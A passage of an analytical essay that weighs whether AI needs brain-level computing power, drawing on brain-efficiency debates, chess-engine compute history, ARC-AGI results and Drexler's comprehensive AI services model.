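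Kokotajlo calls this weak evidence, and the data are thin. Nanjajjar couldn't find figures for many engines, the figure for bird muscle comes from one species, and many of the steam engine figures include the weight of an entire locomotive. Kokotajlo doubts that better data would change the result. The choice of flight as the precedent matters more. Physicists have long known that fusion power depends on temperature, pressure and control of the plasma, but knowing this hasn't made it quick to develop. Flight also evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once, which may mean that flight is the easier problem. And gravity makes the power-to-weight ratio matter for anything that flies under its own power, however it is built, but nobody has shown that FLOP/s constrain thinking in the same way.

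### Could a mind need less computation than a brain?

The first advanced AI might need more computation than a brain, just as aeroplanes need more power than birds. But in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses an imaginary debate with Moravec to argue that someone who really understood cognition could build a mind at least as powerful as a human one with fewer FLOP/s than the brain uses.

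His main argument is about how many steps a machine can take one after another. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second. Under the 100-step rule, a rule of thumb in neuroscience, anything the brain does in the time it takes to perceive something must require no more than about 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing many things at once. A fast enough chip can reproduce this parallel work by doing the operations in turn. Five million units that each perform 200 operations a second perform a billion in total, which a chip running at a billion cycles a second can match if it performs one operation per cycle.

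Slow neurons working in parallel can't generally match a fast chip on a calculation that must be done in sequence. Suppose a calculation has a billion steps, and each step needs the result of the one before. A chip that does a billion steps a second finishes in one second. Neurons would need about 58 days at 200 steps a second, or about 116 days at 100. Adding more neurons wouldn't help, because they couldn't start a step until the previous one was done.

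A brain that needs an answer sooner has to use a method with fewer sequential steps, which can take far more operations in total. For example, to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million names, a computer can check the middle, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat. This takes about 20 comparisons, but each depends on the one before. A machine that had to find the name in one step would need to make a million comparisons at once.

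How much computation this could save depends on the task. Recognising an object seems to need few steps in sequence, even in a machine. The largest DINOv3 model passes an image through only 40 layers, so it gains little from its chip's ability to take a billion steps a second. A long calculation could gain much more, because it needs many steps in sequence.

Yudkowsky similarly argues that exact components can efficiently imitate noisy ones, while noisy components need a lot of duplication to give exact results. Neurons could in principle add 16,986 and 11,398 exactly, but they would need more synapses than a chip needs transistors. Precision is a smaller advantage in tasks such as vision, where approximate calculations are often good enough.

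Yudkowsky also doubts that evolution has brought the brain close to an optimal design. ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the molecule cells use as fuel, may be close to 100 percent efficient, but it is over 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it. Neurons are much younger, and by his estimate the brain uses about half a million times as much energy for its computation as thermodynamics requires. The brain's methods for general intelligence are younger still, and he is confident that they are less than 1 percent as efficient as the best possible methods.

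The argument about serial steps is sound, but nobody has measured how much of the brain's work engineers could rearrange to take advantage of it. The 1 percent figure is a judgment about evolution. Both the argument and the figure concern what is possible with a much better understanding of cognition than anyone had in 2021, and Yudkowsky himself thinks that because of this dependence on knowledge, we can't predict when AI will arrive by comparing computing power.

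### Is the brain already near the limits?

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is about as efficient as a conventional learning machine can be, given its energy supply, its need to stay cool and the amount of experience it gets. If so, AI will have to become more like the brain as engineers approach the same limits.

Part of the case is an estimate of the minimum energy the brain needs. Cannell treats each signal at a synapse as roughly one multiplication at up to 8 bits of precision. Each multiplication takes about 100,000 charge carriers when done with noisy electrical charges, so he calculates that the brain's synapses together need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. He gets a similar minimum for sending signals along the brain's wiring. By his estimate the brain runs on about 10 watts, so it can't use much more than 10 to 100 times the minimum.

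Cannell also answers the argument about serial steps by arguing that the brain is slow because a much faster one with as much memory would overheat. Running the brain's circuits at a billion steps a second would take about 10 megawatts and make them hotter than the surface of the sun. A fast processor, meanwhile, is useful only if data reach it in time, and fetching data from a large memory is slow and takes energy. The brain's synapses both store and process information, so the brain can use its whole memory at once.

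In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a writer called DaemonicSigil strongly criticized the energy calculation, pointing out that the laws of physics don't require multiplication to use noisy charges. Cannell's method needs about 6,000 electronvolts of energy for one 8-bit multiplication. Thermodynamics allows a digital device to do it with less than 0.32 electronvolts, about 19,000 times less. There is also no minimum energy for moving a bit from one place to another. Cannell replied that he had meant ordinary computers of the kind people know how to build, and agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

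Others found problems even with the narrower claim. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* collects the best arguments from a contest to check Cannell's work. One contestant, spxtr, calculated the heat lost in a real 100-metre cable and found that it could carry a bit using about a two-hundredth of the energy in Cannell's lower estimate of the minimum. The researcher Steven Byrnes argued that Cannell was wrong to model a wire as a row of tiny tiles, each of which has to copy the bit from the last. The organiser, who had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's ideas to give a talk on them, judged this model "likely invalid". Before Cannell wrote, some physicists had already doubted that brains were near the limits. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation was anywhere near Landauer's limit.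 In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expected the same of the complicated machinery that sends a single bit along a nerve fibre.

Even if Cannell were right about energy, we wouldn't know how much computation intelligence needs. A brain could use the least possible energy for each signal and still send many more signals than a task requires. Cannell sets aside how efficient people's learned methods are for tasks like developing new physics, and he accepts that brains are probably very inefficient at multiplying large numbers. One commenter on the contest added that a machine's FLOP/s measure results that somebody can check from outside, while a synaptic event is an internal part of a process nobody fully understands.

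Brains use much less energy than current AI. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) puts the difference at orders of magnitude for learning and adaptation over a lifetime. But electricity is cheap. In the discussion that followed *USD250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Byrnes argued that an AI server could use 1,000 times as much power as a brain without its electricity bill mattering much. If a brain uses 20 watts and electricity costs ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that server would cost $2 an hour to power.

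### Brain-inspired networks and the data they need

The better evidence for imitating the brain comes from the history of AI. For decades researchers tried to write programs that recognised objects using hand-designed rules and features. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet easily beat such programs in a major image recognition contest, and neural networks have since come to dominate AI. Cannell takes this as a sign that evolution and engineering are converging on the same solutions.

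Engineers borrowed little from the brain. They kept the idea of many simple units that learn from experience and dropped spikes, most of the brain's anatomy and probably its way of learning. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, note that researchers have tried adding more biological features, such as feedback between layers, but these tend to run poorly on graphics chips. The success of neural networks may therefore show that learning beats hand-written rules on messy problems, and that a parallel design suits parallel chips. It gives much less reason to think that imitating the brain more closely would help.

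The brain's clearest remaining advantage is how little data it needs. Cannell estimates that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from about 100 billion words, while an older person has taken in perhaps 10 billion. The human figure assumes five words a second, day and night, for 64 years, so the real gap must be considerably wider. From the trends of the time, he projected that a language model would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to match human performance. He thinks this is partly because such a model learns words without first experiencing the things they refer to.

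Kokotajlo considered data efficiency one of the more promising reasons to think advanced AI is hard to build, but he didn't accept the argument. There is plenty of data on driving trucks or answering calls, but much less on running companies or designing new chips, so an AI that learned slowly could make many expensive mistakes before it became competent. Larger networks learn from less data, but they might still learn more slowly than people even if they were several orders of magnitude larger than in 2021. Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument, but he suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines would need the energy efficiency of birds.

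Learning from less data might also take more computation. The AI lab Flapping Airplanes is trying to train models on far less data than current ones need. According to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026), the lab's co-founder Aidan Smith suspects these models may be no cheaper to run and could even be larger, and he cites the human brain as a precedent. If Smith is right, the brain may need some of its computing power to make up for its limited experience, and a machine that can learn from the whole internet might need less.

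### Do trained models come to resemble brains?

If networks came to resemble brains without anyone designing them to, that could mean there are only a few good ways to do what brains do. Researchers test for this resemblance by comparing representations, the patterns of activity that an image or a sentence produces in a brain or a network. They typically give both the same images or sentences, fit a formula that predicts the brain's activity from the network's, and test the formula on new ones.

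Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues at Meta trained versions of DINOv3 that differed in size, amount of training and type of image, and compared them with brain scans of eight people who had each seen 10,000 photographs (*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, 2025). Training raised the average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity from 0.03 to 0.09, and the correlation at the best-matching point in the brain reached 0.45. Larger models did only slightly better, with a model of 1.1 billion parameters averaging 0.107 and one of 21 million averaging 0.096.

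Other work suggests that the resemblance helps networks do their tasks. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that networks become more brain-like before they perform well, so brain-like representations may be a step towards good solutions. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers trained language models to be bad at predicting brain activity while remaining good at predicting text. The models became worse at other linguistic tasks, and the paper concludes that language models must resemble the brain to stay competent at language. But brain activity reflects grammar and meaning, so training a model to be bad at predicting it would probably remove some of the model's information about both. That loss would damage the model's language whether or not it had to work like a brain.

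Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate vision models have been getting less brain-like. They compared hundreds of models with recordings from neurons in monkeys. Up to about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, more accurate models also predicted the neurons better, and the best explained about half the variation in the neurons' activity. Beyond that point, more accurate models predicted them worse. EVA-02, a 2023 model that outperforms people on the test, matched the neurons no better than a small model from 2019. The team also asked people to mark the parts of an image they found useful for recognising an object. The most accurate models relied increasingly on other clues, such as background textures. These results don't directly contradict Meta's, because Raugel and colleagues compared versions of a single model with human brains. They do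 show that a machine can recognise objects as well as people while becoming less like a primate brain.

Some of the apparent resemblance may come from the way researchers measure it. A bigger network gives the prediction formula more numbers to work with, which can raise the network's score even if it is no more brain-like. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, cites work in which correcting for this shrank or reversed the advantage of larger language models.

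Researchers also dispute whether models come to resemble each other. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world despite differences in design and data. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) found that wider and deeper networks score as more similar for purely statistical reasons. After a correction for this, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, though the models still agreed increasingly about close neighbours, such as which pictures are most like a given picture. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) showed that the correction itself can make convergence in overall structure disappear, so the question is still open. Even complete agreement among models wouldn't show that brains have the same representations.

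We also couldn't infer how much computation a machine needs from how closely it matches a brain. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, used language models to predict the brain activity of nine people listening to stories. Models with 3 billion parameters did as well as models with 14 billion, although models with 1 to 1.5 billion did worse. Such models need roughly two FLOP per parameter for each word or piece of a word they read, so the 14-billion-parameter models needed almost five times as much compute to run as the 3-billion-parameter models that matched brains equally well. Most methods of compressing the models also preserved the match, even when they made the models worse at handling syntax and discourse.

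This makes sense because the tests measure representations, which Raugel and colleagues define as information that can be computed from a system's activity with a simple formula. Two systems could have the same representations even if one did far more work to obtain them.

### What freedom of method does to the cost

The premise is true, and it helps the objection in one respect. Emulating a brain is one way to do what a brain does, so the most efficient possible method can't need more computing power than the most efficient emulation.

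But the arrival of AI depends on the first workable method people find, which may need far more computing power than the most efficient one. Neither Kokotajlo nor Yudkowsky thinks AI has to imitate the brain, yet they differ on how much computing power it might need. In Kokotajlo's thought experiment, the first workable method is a crude network ten times larger than a brain. Yudkowsky thinks a builder with enough understanding could manage with less computing power than a brain has.

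## How much computing power narrow tasks need

Chess is useful for measuring how much computing power better methods can save. Programs have played each other for decades, and Elo ratings, which measure strength from game results, let researchers compare old programs with new ones and with people. This also makes chess a well-measured test of the objection's second premise, that many useful tasks need far less computation than a brain performs.

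### Chess from Deep Blue to Stockfish

Early chess programs tried to copy how people think about chess. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips*, says this changed after Chess 4.5, a program of the late 1970s whose success suggested that fast hardware might work better. According to *Chess*, a post on the blog Coding Horror, the speed of Deep Blue and its predecessors rose from 50,000 positions a second in 1985 to 200 million in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

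Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, mostly on chips that could only play chess. Moravec estimated that a general-purpose computer would need about 3 million MIPS, or 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, to match it, because chess programs on ordinary computers took about 16,000 instructions to examine a position. That was a thirtieth of the 100 million MIPS he had estimated for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, in which case Kasparov and Deep Blue, who were nearly equal players, were using nearly equal amounts of computation. Moravec took this as support for his brain estimate.

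But nobody had measured how much of his brain Kasparov used for chess. If a machine had reached his level with a three-thousandth of the computing power Moravec estimated for the brain, Moravec could just as easily have said that Kasparov used a three-thousandth of his brain.

Later programs reached that level with much less computing power. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, by having it play thousands of games against slower copies of itself and against older programs. He imitated weaker computers by limiting how many positions it could search. Its rating was about 3,400 on a modern machine and fell to 2,850, roughly Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS. A 486 chip from 1994, the kind found in home computers, runs at about 70 MIPS. By Moravec's conversion, Deep Blue had about 44,000 times the computing power that Stockfish needed to reach Kasparov's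 level.

Hippke repeated the test a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), this time using measurements of Stockfish's speed on real old computers. He concluded that Stockfish would have needed a home computer from 1997, not 1994, to reach Kasparov's level, and he thought the new result was more accurate. Stockfish earned a rating of 2,802 when it examined 68,300 positions per move and 2,977 when it examined 136,500, so it passes Kasparov's level somewhere in between. Deep Blue examined that many positions in less than a thousandth of a second.

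The hardware needed for top-level chess may have existed before 1997. A Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions a second. The ratings assume about 22.5 seconds per move, so the Pentium could search about 140,000 positions per move, which would be enough for a rating near 2,977. A contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* similarly put Stockfish 11 at 2,900 to 2,950 on such a machine.

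These dates are best treated as rough. Hippke's first test reduced speed but not memory, and home computers of the 486 era typically had only 4 to 8 megabytes. Stockfish's rating comes from games between programs, so 2,850 on that scale may not represent quite the same playing strength as Kasparov's 2,850. But by Moravec's figures, a researcher's computer in 1998 did about 500 MIPS, still 6,000 times less than Deep Blue.

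The computation needed for champion-level chess seems to depend on the program, and it fell by a factor of thousands in about 20 years. Kasparov's brain didn't change in that time, but Moravec's reasoning and brain estimate would now imply that he used only between one part in 200,000 and one part in 1.5 million of it to play chess.

The computing power needed can't keep falling for ever. When Hippke halved the number of positions Stockfish searched from its highest value, the program lost only 14 rating points, but it lost 335 at the last halving. He suspected that chess programs were already reaching diminishing returns on very slow machines. He also compared Stockfish with the programs that people ran on home computers, which reached Kasparov's level around 2006. Stockfish's better methods gave it an advantage over these programs equal to about ten years of hardware progress, or two to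 three orders of magnitude. Much of the larger gap with Deep Blue must therefore come from how wastefully Deep Blue searched.

Faster hardware doesn't readily make up for poor methods. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), an old program called Rebel 6 played 1,000 games against Stockfish on a modern computer and lost them all.

### Other narrow systems

Chess may need unusually little computing power because it has exact rules and a small board. Proving theorems looks harder. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Moravec reports that it ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, which is about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions, or roughly 0.15 seconds of a brain's work at Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

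Estimates for systems that learn must also count the computation used in training. The image, speech and translation networks that Drexler compared with parts of the brain need only 10⁹ to 10¹¹ FLOP/s to run. He estimates that training takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP for the image and speech systems and about 10²¹ FLOP for translation.

Like Drexler's sample, this one contains only tasks that machines already do well, so it probably understates how much computing power tasks in general need. The ARC-AGI puzzles are useful here because their designers chose them to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with just 7 million parameters that solves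 some of these puzzles. The model keeps a draft answer and intermediate notes. It revises the notes several times using the puzzle and the draft, then revises the draft using the notes, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. *Less is More* won first place among the papers in the competition built around these puzzles, according to the competition report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

The model solved 44.6 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 percent of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 37.0 and 4.9 percent, but xAI's Grok 4 solved 66.7 and 16.0 percent.

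Training took about three days on four H100 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at low precision, about the same as Carlsmith's figure for the brain, so the training run used at most 10²¹ FLOP. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a released version of the model took 31.9 milliseconds per attempt on one H100, which is at most 3 × 10¹³ FLOP. But the model makes 1,000 attempts at each puzzle, on versions with the colours swapped or the grid turned or shifted, and gives the most common answer. In the paper's tests, this raised its score on ARC-AGI-1 from 29.25 to 40 percent and took a thousand times as much computation.

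The table compares these systems with a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It counts an instruction as one FLOP and allows the Tiny Recursive Model one minute per puzzle. The last column shows how long the training would take at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| System | Running cost (FLOP/s) | Share of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Training cost (FLOP) | Training time at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQP, algebra proof | 5 × 10⁷ | 1/20,000,000 | None | None |
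| Stockfish 8, at Kasparov's level | 7 × 10⁷ to 5 × 10⁸ | 1/15,000,000 to 1/2,000,000 | None | None |
| Deep Speech 2, transcription | 10⁹ | 1/1,000,000 | 10¹⁹ | 3 hours |
| Inception, image labelling | 10¹⁰ | 1/100,000 | 10¹⁹ | 3 hours |
| Google's translation system | 10¹¹ | 1/10,000 | 10²¹ | 12 days |
| Tiny Recursive Model, one attempt | At most 5 × 10¹¹ | At most 1/2,000 | At most 10²¹ | At most 12 days |
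| Deep Blue | 3 × 10¹² | 1/300 | None | None |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 1,000 attempts | At most 5 × 10¹⁴ | At most 1/2 | At most 10²¹ | At most 12 days |

Most of these systems run on a tiny fraction of the brain's estimated computing power, so the second premise holds for them. The last row shows that a small network can still use a lot of computation. The Tiny Recursive Model takes little memory, but with all 1,000 attempts it could use up to half as much computation as a brain would in the same minute. The true figure is probably well below that, since chips rarely run at full speed.

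The systems that need little computing power also solve only some of the tasks. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) describes a simplified successor that scored 50.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the harder test. A year of work on this design had added half a percentage point on ARC-AGI-2. In November 2026, OpenAI's general model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent on the same test, according to ARC Prize.

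The computation a task needs depends on how well someone wants it done. Glass and colleagues' model solved 85.1 percent of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles with 8 rounds of revision, 91.2 percent with 16 and 96.7 percent with 64. In chess, too, each further gain takes more computation than the last.

### Why perception and movement came late

Moravec explained the order in which machines mastered tasks by imagining a "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks. He compared growing computing power to a flood that began to cover the lowlands around 1950 and had reached the foothills by 1998. He expected it to cover the peaks within another fifty years.

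The computing power a machine needs to outperform people at a task depends on how good people are at it. People are poor at arithmetic, so a machine needs very little computing power to do better. But people are so good at seeing that it feels effortless, which makes it easy to underestimate how much computation seeing takes.

Moravec, who had worked on robot vision, estimated how much more computing power was needed as tasks got harder. A computer with 1 MIPS could follow a white line, and one with 100 MIPS could follow a road. Building a rough three-dimensional picture of the surroundings would take 1,000 MIPS, and finding objects in clutter would take 10,000. Researchers had already demonstrated that last task on 10-MIPS machines, but it took about an hour. These figures partly answer the worry about a biased sample, because Moravec was estimating the computing power needed for tasks that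 computers could not yet do at a useful speed.

For most of AI's history, researchers had far less computing power than that. Moravec says the computers available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because tighter budgets cancelled out the falling price of computing. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity.

The shortage of computing power was worse for systems that had to learn. Training an image network like Inception requires about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would take more than 300,000 years at one million operations a second. Once trained, Inception runs on 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which matches Moravec's estimate for finding objects in clutter and is only a hundred-thousandth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain. Some kinds of perception came late because they needed far more than 1 MIPS, though still far less than a whole brain's computing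 power.

### The price of being able to do anything

A machine built for one task may also need fewer resources. Moravec remarked that a universal machine, which can do any task with the right program, may use ten or more times as much as a specialised one. In the extreme case of Deep Blue, the chess chips did the work of 3 million MIPS, but the computer ran at about 1,000 MIPS for any other purpose.

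Roye-Azar and colleagues found a large gap in software too when they trained Llama 3 8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It took 130 times as long per attempt as the Tiny Recursive Model and solved about 2 percent of the puzzles. The result shows how much computing time a design that suits the task can save. It isn't a fair measure of what general models can do, because the researchers used a deliberately simple training method and other language models have done much better.

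The saving disappears when the task changes. In 1992 Moravec tried to run his robot's mapping program on the Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors joined in a grid. The program repeatedly had to line up two different grids, and delays in moving data limited it to about 40 MIPS, which two ordinary desktop workstations could have matched. Because research tasks change often, Moravec thought reprogrammable machines were usually worth the extra cost.

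In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the systems architect Dan Clemmensen suggested chips whose circuits an engineer can rearrange as a compromise. He guessed that adding less than $6,000 worth of them to a high-end desktop computer would give it the power of Deep Blue without restricting it to chess. If so, he said, the hardware for human-level AI already existed, and the rest was "merely" a matter of programming. Human-level AI did not arrive soon afterwards, so either his guess was wrong or the programming was the main difficulty.

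### Computing power or knowledge?

Moravec argued more broadly that AI improves about as fast as researchers get better hardware, citing evidence from chess, computer vision, and speech and handwriting recognition. In the same commentary, the economist Robin Hanson objected that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed limited by computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge, meaning how much information about the world a program had. If they were right, faster computers would not bring the same progress on those problems.

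Moravec replied that these researchers had tried to reproduce only the conscious surface of human thought. He thought most intelligence is unconscious and requires a great deal of computation as well as "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether acquiring that knowledge would speed up as much as hardware did. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if hardware improved suddenly enough, but he still thought computing power determined the rate of progress under the conditions of the time.

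Hanson also asked why funders shouldn't dismiss most AI researchers and spend the money on supercomputers for the rest, if computing power sets the pace. In a simple model Moravec worked through, the hardware for human-level AI arrives in year 20 with 1,000 researchers, in year 17 with 125 researchers and better computers, and in year 14 with only ten researchers. But he doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in time, since progress takes a lot of trial and error and some luck.

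Translation shows how both could be partly right. A translator needs to know a vast number of words and idioms, and machine translation was one of AI's early disappointments. The fastest supercomputers of 1998 did more than ten times as many operations a second as Google's 2016 system needs, so they were fast enough to run it 18 years before it existed. Researchers lacked a way to get the knowledge into the machine.

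Training the translation system took about 100 times as much computation as training the image or speech system, and it also required a huge amount of translated text. Hanson's distinction therefore matters more for the computation needed to train a system than for the computation needed to run it. A task can take very little computation to perform and still not be automated for decades, until someone has the data and computing power to train a system to do it.

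### Who pays for the training

This is the main difficulty with using the computing power needed to run a model as evidence for the second premise. Even the computing power used to train a small model can be misleading, because developers can make such a model by distillation, or training it to imitate a larger one. That figure then leaves out the training of the larger model, which took most of the computing power.

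Moravec had expected something like this. He pointed out that each animal has to learn for itself, but a robot can copy what another robot has learned. He imagined factory supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of any computer that would fit in a robot. They would learn from large sets of examples and distil the results into efficient programs for the robots to run.

Drexler answers that developers need to train a system only once and can then make any number of copies. Training the translation system, for example, takes 10²¹ FLOP, far more than the 10¹¹ FLOP needed to translate a sentence. Once the system and its copies have translated ten billion sentences, training adds only another 10¹¹ FLOP per sentence. Drexler also argues that training needn't take long. With 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the image and speech systems would train in hours and the translation system in weeks, while children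 take months or years to learn comparable skills. He acknowledges that the networks need far more examples than children do and generalise less well.

Sharing makes a system cheap for its users, but somebody must first be able to afford the whole training run. A forecast of when a narrow system will first appear should therefore focus on its training cost. The running cost matters more for how quickly the system will spread afterwards.

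Sharing one model's training among many copies also works only if the copies keep doing the task the original learned. The Tiny Recursive Model gives each puzzle its own learned identifier. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the correct identifiers with blank or random ones, the model's score fell from 40 percent to zero. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) explains that such models train from scratch on the competition's own tasks. A new set of puzzles would apparently need new training, so a developer couldn't spread the training computation over many users as Google can with translation.

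Hand-written programs can also take a lot of computing power to develop. Stockfish 8 didn't learn from data, but its developers test changes by having the program play thousands of fast games on modern computers. Nobody in 1997 could have tested so many versions so quickly. So although a computer from that year could have run Stockfish 8, programmers at the time might not have been able to write it.

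### Which tasks are cheap

On this evidence, the tasks that need the least computing power have exact rules and a clear test of success, as chess and algebra do. A programmer can write the rules down, and the machine can search through possibilities without any other information about the world. Champion-level chess takes less than a millionth of the brain's estimated computing power.

Recognising and converting patterns, at least in limited forms such as labelling a picture or translating a sentence, also takes little computing power, but learning to do it takes much more. It suits narrow systems when there are plenty of examples and the same task recurs often, since one training run can then serve millions of users.

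Tasks that keep changing are the hardest to do with little computing power, because a system has to work out something new each time and can't rely on computation done during its development. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that people can solve. R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1 percent when the test came out in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later did far better, but its standard run cost $26,098. We can't tell from that price how much computation the games require, since champion-level chess also seemed to require a supercomputer in 1997 and later ran on ordinary computers.

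## Whether narrow systems add up to general ability

Narrow systems could add up to general ability only if together they could handle tasks that none of them was built to do. Drexler made the fullest case that they could do this in 2019, in the same report that compared machine tasks with parts of the brain.

### General ability as a collection of services

Drexler calls the model "comprehensive AI services". A service is something an AI system does for a user or another system with limited time and resources, such as translating a document or planning a route. He asks when there will be a service for every task, and doesn't assume that one machine will do them all. The crucial service is developing new services. He argues that a collection that includes it can extend itself to new tasks and is already a general artificial intelligence, even if no single system in it is general.

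Companies divide knowledge among specialists. A chemical manufacturer needs organic chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers. These specialists can train at the same time because a chemist needs to know very little accounting, and the managers who coordinate them need only a small part of what each knows. Drexler thinks machines will divide up knowledge for the same reasons.

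The collection also has to send each task to the right service. Drexler suggests doing this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that neural networks use to represent things. It would work roughly as follows.

1. A network turns the task into a list of numbers, *t*, which reflects the kind of task, its subject, the output required and any limits on time or size.
2. Each service has its own list, *s*. Developers train the two sets of lists together, so that a task ends up close to the services that do it well.
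3. The system measures how close they are, for example by cosine similarity, (*t* · *s*) / (|*t*| |*s*|). This is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and usually near 0 when they are unrelated.
4. The system runs the closest service, or combines several.

Finding the closest match takes little computation. A 2017 algorithm could find about 100 near matches among more than 10 million lists in milliseconds on one processor, and the retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products.

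Drexler pictures the services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks, with broader services as larger tiles. When a task falls in a gap, where no service can do it yet, a slower system trains a new service to do it. If that fails, AI research systems look for new designs, training methods and data. The first user of a new service therefore waits longest and pays most.

If this worked, general ability could take little compute to run. Suppose the collection contains a thousand services, each needing as much compute as Google's 2016 translation system. A request that uses one service would take about 10¹¹ FLOP/s, a ten-thousandth of Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, no matter how many other services are idle. Training all thousand would take about 10²⁴ FLOP.

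Most of the hard work lies in developing new services. The service that does this must find out what an unfamiliar task requires, obtain suitable data and recognise when the result is good enough. These abilities are much of what people mean by general intelligence, so the collection might be general only because that one service is. Drexler answers that AI research also divides into narrow tasks. By 2017, researchers had automated the search for better network designs and learning procedures. But people still had to define the options the programs searched through, and Drexler expected AI research to depend on human insight for some time.

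### One model trained on everything

In a 2018 talk, Drexler said of the alternative, a single system that learns about everything in the world by pursuing one objective, "I don't think that's a coherent idea." He asked what reward could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and controlling tennis-playing robots, and why anyone would think of them as one task. In his report, he similarly predicted diminishing returns from trying to make one system cover all of human knowledge.

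A month after the report came out, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, a language model trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Learning chemistry helps a model predict a chemistry textbook, and learning Greek helps it predict a Greek grammar book, so the same objective rewards both. Tennis is harder to learn this way because text contains much less about how to move a racket.

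Drexler's own example of translation helps to explain why breadth is useful. He noted that a translation system would do better if it knew about psychology, history, geophysics and chemistry, since the books it translates cover those subjects. He concluded that a system could have very broad knowledge and still do only one task. But once a model has that knowledge, developers can adapt the model to other tasks with comparatively little extra training, or simply by describing the task in words.

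After GPT-4 came out in 2023, he acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and that language models had shown how one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He also thought language models had considerably weakened his argument that putting so many abilities into one system would be too complicated. But he still thought the services model fitted the facts quite well. Companies were adapting general models to particular jobs with extra training and instructions, and combining different models and tools in larger systems.

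The services model was therefore better at predicting how people would use AI than how they would build it. OpenAI says its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, analyse scientific data, build websites and test software. A user could see each of these as a separate service, but one general model does them all.

### Specialists against general models

A general model may do many tasks but do each one worse than a specialist. In that case, a collection of specialists would remain the better route to high ability. Recent evidence is mixed, but it has moved towards general models.

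One of the most detailed comparisons is in protein design. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, and biologists want to design small proteins, called binders, that do the same. They normally use specialised AI models such as RFdiffusion, which generates protein shapes. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models could design proteins using reasoning and code.

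The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) describes two laboratory experiments that OpenAI ran with the protein company Onava. In the first, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. For one target, IL-7Rα, the model first proposed ways in which the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes and building blocks. Specialised models then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and helped choose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9 percent) bound to their targets. In the second experiment, GPT-6 models rewrote the binding loops of six existing nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound to the target.

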